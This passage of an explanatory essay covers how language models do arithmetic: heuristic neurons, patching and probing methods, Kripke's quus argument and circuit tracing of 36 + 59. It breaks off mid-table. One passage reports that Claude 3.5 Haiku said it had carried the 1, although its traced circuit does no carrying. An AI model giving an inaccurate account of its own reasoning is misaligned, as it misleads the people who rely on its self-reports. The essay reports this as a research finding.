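# Bag-of-heuristics findings on language-model arithmetic and whether they leave a single rule to find

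## What it means to say that a network computes addition

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. No programmer gives it a routine for arithmetic, yet such models answer many short sums correctly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs, have looked inside several of these models to find out how. The mechanisms they report do not look much like the arithmetic taught in schools. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the arithmetic of four models to many small pattern-detectors whose contributions add together, and concluded that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor simply recall answers.

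A pupil who adds 36 and 59 by the column method adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 95. A language model may also print 95 although nothing inside it corresponds to writing the 5 and carrying the 1. In what sense did the model add, rather than perform some other operation that also gives 95 here?

### Three claims about computing addition

People who say that a network computes addition may mean any of three things. They may mean that its outputs match a table of sums, at least over some range of numbers. They may mean that it runs an addition algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that yields sums because of how its steps fit together. Or they may mean that addition is the standard for judging its outputs, so if it prints 94 for 36 + 59, it has made a mistake rather than correctly computed something else.

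Outputs can match a table of sums even when nothing is being added. Suppose a parcel depot has a wall chart with rows and columns numbered 0 to 9 and a locker number in each cell. A clerk reads two digits off a parcel, finds the cell and puts the parcel in that locker. By coincidence, every locker number equals the sum of its two digits, so 7 and 8 lead to locker 15. The chart agrees with a table of sums in all 100 cells, but nobody in the depot adds anything. Looking up a cell is a procedure, but it would work equally well for any 100 numbers, so it is hardly an addition algorithm. The chart also doesn't have to match the sums to be correct. If the manager reassigns parcels marked 7 and 8 to locker 40 and changes the cell, the chart no longer matches, but no one has made an arithmetical error.

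Someone can also be adding even when their output doesn't match the addition table. A pupil who forgets to carry will write 85 for 36 + 59, but we would naturally say that she was adding and made a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* uses this kind of slip to make the point that an occasional error casts no doubt on whether a person means addition by "+". In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) gives the general principle that meaning something by an expression does not guarantee that a speaker will use it correctly, only that there is a fact about whether the use was correct. He was writing about speakers and thinkers, so applying the principle to a network takes further argument.

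A harder case is a person whose errors are regular. Suppose she answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7, always one too low. She might be adding badly or correctly computing a slightly different function, and her answers fit both descriptions equally well.

### Quus, and the demand for a fact

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this kind of doubt into a general argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book that presents a line of thought he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should have been 5, because all along she has used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke names quus:

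x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 20 quus 30 is 50, as with ordinary addition, while 68 quus 57 is 5. The pair from the earlier example, 36 quus 59, also gives 5, because 59 is not less than 57. Quus is an odd function, but it is well defined, and every sum the person has ever done fits it as well as it fits plus.

The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, 125 is correct in an arithmetical sense whatever anyone means by "+", but it is correct in a metalinguistic sense only if this person uses "+" to mean addition. The sceptic disputes that she does. He grants that her memory is perfect and that she calculates without error, so he is asking what makes it true that she meant plus, rather than how she could know it.

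Kripke concedes that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, he argues, "there must be some fact about my past usage" that refutes it. He sets two conditions on such a fact, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes in full. The fact must constitute the speaker's meaning plus and not quus, and it must show how she is justified in answering 125, since otherwise her answer would be an arbitrary leap. Kripke allows any kind of fact about the speaker, including facts about her behaviour, mental images and brain states.

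One reply is that she learned a procedure as well as a list of examples. She adds two numbers by counting out a heap of marbles for each, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. Kripke's sceptic answers that she has only ever counted finitely many heaps, so perhaps by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. Any instruction that explains "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way, so no explanation rules out every deviant reading.

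Kripke's argument bears on language models because they too have only a finite record. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) replace the person's past sums with a model's training data. In their view, success on the training examples, or on any finite set of harder examples, does not by itself establish that the model has acquired the rule for other cases. They also consider Kripke's own solution, in which an answer counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. They observe that this practice determines which answers are correct but does not show what capacity produces them. If they are right, the people who use and correct a network could hold it to the standard of addition without knowing what algorithm it uses.

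### Why the inside of a network looks promising

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke's sceptic allows a person access to all the facts about her mind and behaviour that might bear on what she meant. This is a thought experiment for humans, since nobody has such a record of a brain, but a researcher studying a network with public weights comes close to having that access. She can read every weight, record every intermediate value, run the same sum a thousand times, and change one part while holding the rest fixed.

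Internal evidence can also distinguish between functions that a list of outputs cannot. Anyone can test for quus in its original form by typing 68 + 57 and seeing whether the model prints 5. But the number 57 is arbitrary, and the sceptic can choose a larger threshold that nobody has tested. Past answers will then fit both functions, though the network's internals might still distinguish them. A network that computes such a function would probably contain a part that responds when a number crosses the threshold and some way for that part to override the sum. Researchers can look for such a part. If they instead found that the same components handle small and large numbers the same way, they would have some reason to favour plus that the outputs alone did not supply.

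The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, by a teacher of a course on philosophical issues in AI, comes to internal evidence by considering how teachers assess children. Teachers ask a child to show her work as well as marking her answers, and they forgive a few slips if the method is right. A language model can also write out its working, but the post points out that this is just more output and may not show the process that led to the answer. That leaves direct inspection of the network, which the author thought was limited to fairly simple toy networks. This seems too pessimistic for arithmetic, since Nikankin and colleagues inspected ordinary pretrained models, the largest of which, Llama3-70B, has 70 billion parameters.

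Kripke considered machines among the facts that might settle whether someone means addition, and he argued that a machine whose operations embody addition does not answer the sceptic either. We could learn a great deal about a network's algorithm from a diagram of its circuit without learning which outputs would be mistakes. Boghossian raises the difficulty for speakers, arguing that a disposition to use a word in a certain way implies at most that one will use it that way, not that one should.

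### How a transformer answers "226 – 68 ="

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. The account below describes how Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, computes a subtraction that Nikankin and colleagues use as their running example. The model processes addition in much the same way.

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. In Llama 3 each whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so "226 – 68 =" consists of four: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The model therefore never receives 226 as the separate digits 2, 2 and 6, which the column method requires. Its answer, 158, is also one token, and the model has to produce it in a single pass, one run of the network from input to next token with no written steps in between.

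Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. Every layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

In the first layer, the MLP mostly adds detail about the individual numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons there that respond to recognisable kinds of numbers. One is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers that end in 8. At this stage, the model has not yet combined information about 226 and 68. It will produce its answer from the vector at the last position, the equals sign, which initially contains no information about either number.

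Attention heads gather information about the numbers and the operator at the last position. Three heads matter for all four arithmetic operations. One copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. To check that each head carries only information about the token at its source position, the researchers cut off every earlier flow of information into that position, and the circuit performed as well as before. Addition and subtraction each need six heads, four of which they share.

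From about layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at the last position do the rest. An MLP neuron is a unit that becomes active to some degree, depending on what is in the residual stream, and then adds a fixed vector of its own in proportion. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations of the neurons in a layer, and v₁, v₂ and so on are their fixed vectors, the output of the MLP is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Some directions in this vector space make particular answers more likely. For instance, a neuron whose fixed vector points towards the numbers from 150 to 180 makes all of those answers, including 158, somewhat more likely whenever it is active.

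After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit of 158 exceeds that of 157 by 2, then 158 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Many neurons that each add a little to one answer's logit can therefore make that answer much more likely than nearby numbers.

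### How researchers find the parts that matter

Much of a model with billions of parameters has nothing to do with arithmetic, so researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that accounts for most of the network's behaviour on one task. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 problems per operation to search for an arithmetic circuit and another 100 per operation to evaluate it, including only problems that the model answers correctly.

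Their main tool was activation patching, which means copying a part's activity from one run into another. The researcher runs "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38, and stores the activity of every component. She then runs "226 – 68 =", but replaces the activity of a single attention head or MLP layer with its stored value from the other problem. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that component was carrying something relevant. With r for the original answer, r′ for the answer to the other problem, P for probabilities before the patch and P* for probabilities after it, the measured effect is

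E = ½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

Suppose a patch halves the probability of 158, from 0.8 to 0.4, and triples that of 38, from 0.01 to 0.03. The first fraction is then 2, the second is 1, and E is 1.5. The researchers averaged E over many problems for each component. Patching most attention heads made almost no difference, while patching the MLP layers generally had large effects.

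Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher switches off a part of the network and measures how much worse the model does. The researcher either sets the part's activity to zero or replaces that activity with its average over many problems. Using the average removes what the part contributes to the specific problem while keeping its activity at a typical level.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to find where in the network a piece of information is available. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 possible numbers, and tested it on problems not used in training. The probes succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the later MLPs put the answer there. Probes alone would be weak evidence, since a classifier can pick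 up information that the model never uses, but these results agree with the patching results, which are causal.

Faithfulness, finally, measures how much of the model's behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces. The researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with its average activity and takes the logit of the correct answer, divided by the highest logit of any token. Call this NL. She compares the result with two extremes, the intact model M and a model in which every component is at its average, written ∅:

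faithfulness = (NL(circuit) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

For problems the model gets right, NL(M) is 1. If NL were 0.2 with everything averaged out and 0.96 with the circuit left in place, faithfulness would be 0.76 / 0.8, or 0.95. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four operations and 0.97 on addition. For addition, the circuit consisted of six attention heads and the MLP layers.

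These high scores are good evidence that the researchers found the relevant part of the model. They do not mean that the circuit gets 97 per cent of all sums right. The researchers calculated the scores from logits, as a proxy for accuracy, and tested only problems that had operands no larger than 300 and that the full model already answers correctly.

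## Heuristic neurons and the bag-of-heuristics result

The addition circuit in Llama3-8B includes whole MLP layers, each with more than ten thousand neurons. This description is too coarse to show how the model computes the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated their search one neuron at a time.

### From whole layers to 3,200 neurons

The researchers patched each neuron separately and ranked the neurons by their average effect on the answer. Most had almost no effect. The circuit stayed highly faithful when they kept only 200 neurons (about 1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and late layers, where the answer first appears, and replaced each of the others in those layers with its average activity. Llama3-8B has 16 such layers, which gives 3,200 important neurons for each operation. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for any one operation were unique to it, so the researchers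 analysed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits.

They repeated the main experiments on the larger Llama3-70B and on two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and reported similar results. But the older models are poor at arithmetic. When both numbers are between 0 and 300, the two Llama models get 97 per cent of additions right, while Pythia-6.9B gets 30 per cent and GPT-J gets 23 per cent. The circuit experiments used only problems that a model answers correctly, so the findings for the older models describe only how they reach the minority of their answers that are right.

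### What a heuristic neuron does

A neuron's role depends on what makes it fire and what it adds to the residual stream when it does. To see what makes a neuron fire, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on a grid of problems, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and plotted the neuron's activity at each point. Many of the plots showed easily recognisable patterns, such as stripes or diagonal bands. To see what a neuron adds, they used the logit lens, which converts the neuron's fixed output vector directly into token scores, as though it were the final state of the residual stream.

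A heuristic neuron is an MLP neuron that fires on a simple numerical pattern and typically raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. The researchers sorted the patterns into five types by looking at the plots. The examples below are all neurons they report in Llama3-8B.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example | Tokens it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | sums from 240 to 270 (layer 31) | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
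| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | differences divisible by 8 (layer 29) | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Digit pattern | the digits of an operand or the result fit a template | sums with 6 in the tens place (layer 31) | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | a number minus itself (layer 30) | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small set (division only) | quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 (layer 24) | 8, 446, 770, 7 |

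All the examples in the table are direct heuristics, which depend on both numbers and raise the scores of plausible answers. Some are much cleaner than others. The division neuron, for example, raises the scores of 8 and 7, which belong to its set, but also those of 446 and 770, which do not.

An indirect heuristic responds to one of the operands, and its vector often carries information for later layers rather than an answer. One neuron in layer 17 fires on additions in which an operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Nine of the ten tokens it raises most end in 2, including 542, 792 and 372. If both operands leave a remainder of 2, their sum leaves a remainder of 4, so the tokens ending in 2 can't be the answer, and the neuron seems to carry information about an operand instead.

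### How the researchers matched neurons to patterns

With 3,200 neurons per operation, the researchers needed an automatic test. Take the pattern "the result lies between 150 and 180" for subtraction. With both numbers between 0 and 300 and no negative answers, 4,216 problems fit it. The test finds the 4,216 problems on which the neuron is most active and counts how many of them also fit the pattern. If k problems fit a pattern,

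score = (problems that fit the pattern and are among the neuron's top k) / k

A neuron counts as implementing the heuristic if its score reaches 0.6, which here means at least 2,530 problems in common. For direct heuristics, the researchers first multiply the neuron's activity on each problem by the score its fixed vector gives to the correct answer, so a neuron that fires on the right problems but promotes the wrong tokens fails the test.

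Under this test, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. Many neurons have several labels. The sum neuron in the first row of the table also matches the range from 250 to 300 and the digit pattern for a 5 in the tens place.

The 91 per cent figure depends on several choices the researchers made. They had no independent record of which neurons implement which heuristics, so they estimated by hand how many false and missed matches different thresholds would produce, and chose 0.6 on that basis. They also tested only a selection of ranges and remainders, so a neuron that fires from 105 to 205 would be classified under 100 to 200.

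A score of 0.6 is also much harder to reach for some patterns than for others. About 9 per cent of the subtraction problems have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that range would score about 0.09. But the first number is even in about half of the problems, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 0.5, and one with a fairly weak tendency to fire on even numbers could reach 0.6. The 91 per cent therefore probably includes some neurons that fit their labels closely and others that fit loosely.

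The remaining 9 per cent, about 288 neurons per operation, affect the answer just as the others do, but Nikankin and colleagues could not name a pattern in their plots. They acknowledge that these neurons may also implement heuristics, ones that nobody has thought of yet.

### How 226 – 68 becomes 158

The problem 226 – 68 fits many of the patterns. Its first number is even, its second number ends in 8 (the pattern for an indirect heuristic neuron in layer 16), and its answer lies between 150 and 180 (the pattern for a direct heuristic neuron in layer 24). Each neuron makes a whole group of answers more likely, and 158 belongs to more of these groups than any other number, so the model can reach 158 without a neuron specific to that answer.

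A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the model had only four direct heuristic neurons active on this problem, and each added 1 to the logit of every answer that fits its pattern:

| Candidate answer | From 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
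| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 173 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Four rough patterns are enough to single out 158. The three remainder patterns repeat together every 30 numbers, so the closest other numbers that fit all three are 128 and 188, and the range neuron excludes both. A logit lead of 1 makes 158 about 2.7 times as likely as each of the next-highest-scoring numbers. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, their contributions differ in size, and some fail to fire when they should.

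If a researcher switches off the neuron for even results in the simplified version, 158 and 173 tie at 3. With dozens of other neurons at work, losing one heuristic would usually matter less, but accuracy should still fall more on problems that fit the missing heuristic than on problems that do not.

### Knocking out the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues tested that prediction by setting the activity of every neuron with a given label to zero. For each heuristic, they measured the model's accuracy on 100 problems that fit it and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the matching problems fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent to about 66. For most heuristics, it fell less on the other problems.

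The researchers found two reasons why accuracy did not fall further, both consistent with the heuristics producing the answers. First, some neurons do not fire on every problem that fits their label, so switching them off makes no difference on the problems where they were already inactive. Second, each problem fits several unrelated heuristics, so the others can still produce the correct answer when some are switched off.

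In a second experiment, they chose which neurons to switch off by problem rather than by heuristic. For each problem the model answered correctly, they listed the heuristics that fit its operands and correct result, then switched off the neurons with the highest matching scores for those heuristics. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that did not fit the problem. Accuracy fell far more when they switched off neurons from the fitting heuristics, in both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The effect was weaker in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

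Someone who knows only the two numbers in a problem and the neurons' labels can predict fairly well which neurons the model needs for that problem. It is less clear whether the experiment supports the idea that the model uses a bag of independent rules. The researchers used the correct result to choose which neurons to switch off, so the chosen set would include many neurons that push towards that result. Switching those off would make the model less accurate under almost any explanation of why they fire.

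### Why some answers are wrong

A bag of heuristics could fail on a problem because too few heuristics apply to it, or because those that apply raise the correct answer's logit too little. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the correct answer's logit, based on how strongly each neuron fired and how much its vector favoured that answer. This total was slightly higher for the problems the model answered correctly.

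They conclude that the model mostly fails because its heuristics promote the right answer too weakly. The evidence is thin. It rests on a slight difference in the average total support for the correct answer over 100 problems, and an answer with strong support can still lose to a neighbour with stronger support. Comparing the correct answer with its closest rival on each problem would test the explanation better.

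### When the heuristics appear in training

The bag of heuristics might develop late in training and replace an earlier method. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B, which has public saved copies from many stages of training. They analyzed the final copy, from step 143,000, and earlier ones at intervals of 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest at which they judged the model's arithmetic to be good.

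The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. The earliest copy already had some of them, with the same labels, and each later copy had more. Earlier copies also had heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but at each stage the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for 79 per cent, on average, of what the heuristics contributed to performance. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer, as in the second knock-out experiment, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. This suggests that no separate method was producing the answers before the final set was complete.

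At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B answers 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions correctly, so its training history cannot show whether a model that becomes good at arithmetic keeps its early heuristics or replaces them with something better. The analysis also omits training before step 23,000, when the model might have relied on memorised answers.

### The same neurons in symbols, word problems and code

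All of these experiments used bare expressions such as "226 – 68 =". If the heuristic neurons responded only to that format, they would be closer to learned responses to one kind of text than to parts of a general ability to calculate. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this by giving three Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) the same calculations as symbolic expressions, Python code and short word problems. A word problem for 36 + 59 might describe someone who has 36 apples and buys 59 more. The models had to give every answer as a single token.

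For each format and operation, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers using two-stage patching. A fast approximation picked out 2,000 candidates per layer, and exact patching of those candidates then gave the top 200. Overlap among the three formats was greatest when the researchers kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. It fell as they added lower-ranked neurons, which were more often specific to one format.

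The neurons common to all three formats were important in each. When the researchers kept these neurons and replaced the other late-layer MLP neurons with their average activity, the model retained nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction, as long as the common neurons were drawn from large enough lists, of roughly 100 to 500 per layer. Removing only the common neurons damaged performance quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout, so the result concerns the last part of the computation.

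Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that a model gets right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the common neurons from the successful run, for example on the Python version, into the failed run on the symbolic version. For addition and subtraction, this repaired more than 97 per cent of the failures with about 50 neurons per layer. For multiplication, it repaired 80 to 85 per cent. For division, transfers from word problems repaired about 90 per cent, but transfers from code were less reliable and got worse as they included more neurons. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

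The researchers infer that failures in one format come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. The transfers support only part of this inference. By the time these late neurons fire in the successful run, the model has largely computed the answer, and many of them directly promote it, so copying their activity into the failed run also copies the answer. This shows that the failed run can still turn such activity into the right token, but not where that run went wrong. The same transfer could still correct the answer if the attention heads had passed on the wrong numbers from a word problem, or if earlier layers had processed a line of code incorrectly.

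Naganna and colleagues also checked whether the common neurons do the same job in each format by applying the matching test, with its 0.6 threshold, to each format separately. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 53.9 per cent of the neurons they compared for addition fell into exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats. The rate was between 20 and 25 per cent for each of the other operations and averaged 30.6 per cent over all four. These rates are well above chance, which was about 5 per cent for addition. A less strict measure, which divides the number of families that two formats share for a neuron by the number that appear in either format, averaged 0.75. Most neurons therefore keep much of their role from one format to another, but often not all of it.

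The labels also covered fewer neurons than in the earlier study. Of the 784 common neurons for addition in the 8-billion-parameter model, 594 (about 76 per cent) matched at least one heuristic. Naganna and colleagues tested three Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and they tightly controlled the formats, so they leave open whether the result extends to other models or to harder mathematics.

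### Neither an algorithm nor memorisation?

Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation, and their case against memorisation is good. There are 90,601 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, and a model that had memorised their sums would need to store an answer for each pair. The neurons they found respond more broadly. One that fires whenever the first number is even responds to about half of all the pairs. The results on word problems and code are also evidence against memorisation, since a memorised string such as "36 + 59 =" would not help with a story about apples. The researchers do describe the heuristics as memorised rules, but memorising a rule that covers thousands of sums is very different from memorising the sums.

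Their case against an algorithm is weaker. They argue partly that Llama3-8B makes mistakes, whereas a genuine algorithm would in theory be fully reliable. But a network could also make occasional errors because it carries out an algorithm imprecisely, like a pupil who forgets to carry a digit.

The researchers also stress that the heuristics are independent and combined in no particular order. But every MLP layer adds up contributions from its neurons, so an algorithm that ran in these layers would look much the same. An engineer who examined a pocket calculator one logic gate at a time would find many parts that each respond to a simple pattern of inputs, and no part that adds. To find the algorithm, she would have to trace how the gates connect. The knock-out experiments show that the heuristic neurons matter, but they do not trace how the indirect heuristics in earlier layers feed the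 direct ones in later layers.

That gap matters because many of the heuristics concern the result. When Naganna and colleagues labelled the common addition neurons on symbolic problems, nearly four-fifths of the labels were about the sum rather than either operand. If a neuron fires exactly when a sum leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 5, its input must already combine information about the remainders of both numbers, and the rule for combining remainders is the same for every pair. Calling the neuron a heuristic describes when it fires but doesn't explain how its input came to combine the remainders. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues have since examined that step in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they found 28 neurons that jointly compute the sum and fall into groups by the period of their firing.

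In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng and colleagues reach a conclusion about multiplication similar to that of Nikankin and colleagues. They argue that models first learn shortcuts that depend on few input tokens and later add more complicated ones, without ever learning the multiplication algorithm. They may well be right, but multiplication is harder than addition for these models, so evidence that models multiply using shortcuts does not settle whether they also add that way.

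The five types of heuristic also came from people looking at plots, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Other researchers found more order when they sorted neurons in the same model differently. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position, such as the 7 and the 1 in the units place of 347 + 231, and found largely separate groups for units, tens and hundreds. They then copied a group's activity from one addition into another. Copying the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced the intended answer in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds.

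Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons are fragments of these digit groups. In a small sample, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group, as expected if they are right, though they call this evidence preliminary. The digit groups are also far larger than the sets of heuristic neurons, covering on average about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in each layer, and the main experiments avoided sums that involve carrying. In extra tests with carries, swapping one group usually changed its own digit without passing a carry to the next, so the groups alone don't perform the column method. The results do show that a collection of neurons can look like a bag of heuristics under one classification and fairly well organised under another.

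Nikankin and colleagues restrict their claim to models whose tokens can contain several digits, since a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Baeumel and colleagues also examined a model that reads single digits, Google's Gemma 2 9B. Given 347 + 231, Gemma only has to produce the 5 of 578 in its first pass and can leave the 7 and the 8 for later passes. In that first pass, the researchers found a very large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a group for the tens digit that shrinks sharply after a few layers, and no group for the units. The tens group may be there to check whether a carry will change the hundreds digit, which Gemma has to write first.

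## Parallel paths for the rough size and the last digit

Nikankin and colleagues showed that Llama3-8B needs its heuristic neurons, but they did not trace how neurons in earlier layers feed those in later ones. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two companion papers that follow such connections through a single sum, 36 + 59. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) present the method in *Circuit Tracing* and use the sum as a test case. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it to many tasks in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and look for other places where the model uses the same parts as in the sum. Both papers study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

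The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it had to answer in a single pass. They concluded that Haiku estimates the sum and works out its last digit in parallel, then combines the two. Haiku gets every two-digit sum in this format right. An 18-layer research model studied for comparison has similar but less precise parts and gets 98.6 per cent right.

### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

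A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of up to 30 million units called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Training pushed the features to reproduce the real MLPs' outputs while keeping nearly all features inactive at any one time. In the largest version for Haiku, an average of about 235 features are active per token.

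The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affect one another on one prompt. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection. The arrows into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Suppose t receives 0.8 from a feature for "the first number ends in 6" and 0.7 from a feature for "the second number ends in 9", and its threshold is 1. The two together activate t, but neither would do so alone.

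This arithmetic is exact only because the researchers take two things from the real model without explaining them. They hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and they add error nodes to supply the difference wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The full graph is still too large to read, so they remove the least influential nodes and group similar features by hand. Removing nodes typically cuts their number tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

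### Features plotted over 10,000 sums

To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers made the same kind of grid plot as Nikankin and colleagues, here covering every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these operand plots, a feature that depends on only one of the numbers produces stripes parallel to an axis. A feature for the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum, such as 40 + 52 and 41 + 51, lie on one diagonal. A feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 produces a grid of 100 separate points.

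For sums in this range, the plot shows exactly when the feature fires. This mattered because the researchers had made many mistakes when they labelled features from samples of ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit the samples equally well, but the plot shows that the feature doesn't fire for 37 + 58, which also ends in 5.

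### Two routes from 36 and 59 to 95

The table gives the main features on each route, with the researchers' labels slightly reworded.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | near 30; near 59 | ends in 6; ends in 9 |
| Preparing to add | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Lookup | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
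| Property of the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The features in the last row then together activate features for a sum ending in 95, and all of these features favour the answer 95. The labels in the rough-size column are approximate. "Near 92", for example, describes a band of sums on a plot that includes the true sum, 95. Ameisen and colleagues divide the rough-size features into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision path.

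Nothing in this account corresponds to carrying a 1, but when the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it wrote that it had carried the 1. They also traced how Haiku produced 95 in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as when the prompt contained only the sum.

### Why the circuit needs a lookup step

It might seem simpler for a feature to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues show why no feature can. Before the threshold, a feature's total input is a sum of contributions. If nothing has yet combined the two numbers, that total has the form g(a) + h(b), with one part from the first number and one from the second (any constant can go into either). Now compare four small sums:

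[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Both sides contain the same four terms. If the feature fires on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above the threshold, so at least one bracket on the right must be too. The feature therefore also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

Each lookup feature recognises a particular pair of last digits, such as 6 and 9. A later feature for "ends in 5" can then combine the outputs of all the lookup features whose digits add up to a number ending in 5. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, one for each ordered pair, compared with 10,000 for all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Lindsey and colleagues compare this smaller table to the one-digit addition table that many people know by heart.

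On its own, this part of the circuit resembles the parcel depot's wall chart. It maps the last digits 6 and 9 to 5, but the same kind of wiring could have mapped them to 4. Any argument that the whole process is addition therefore has to rest on how the model uses the table.

### Why two partial answers are enough

The last digit of 36 + 59 narrows the answer to numbers ending in 5, such as 75, 85, 95 and 105, and the rough size narrows it to numbers in a band around 92. The model doesn't need a separate step to compare the two sets of candidates, because both paths add to the same logits.

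The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Haiku. Suppose the last-digit route adds 3 to the logit of every number ending in 5. Suppose also that the rough-size route adds 4 to the logit of its estimate, and 0.5 less for each whole number away from it, down to zero.

| Candidate | Last digit adds | Size adds (estimate 92) | Total | Size adds (estimate 89) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
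| 85 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 89 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 92 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 95 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4 |
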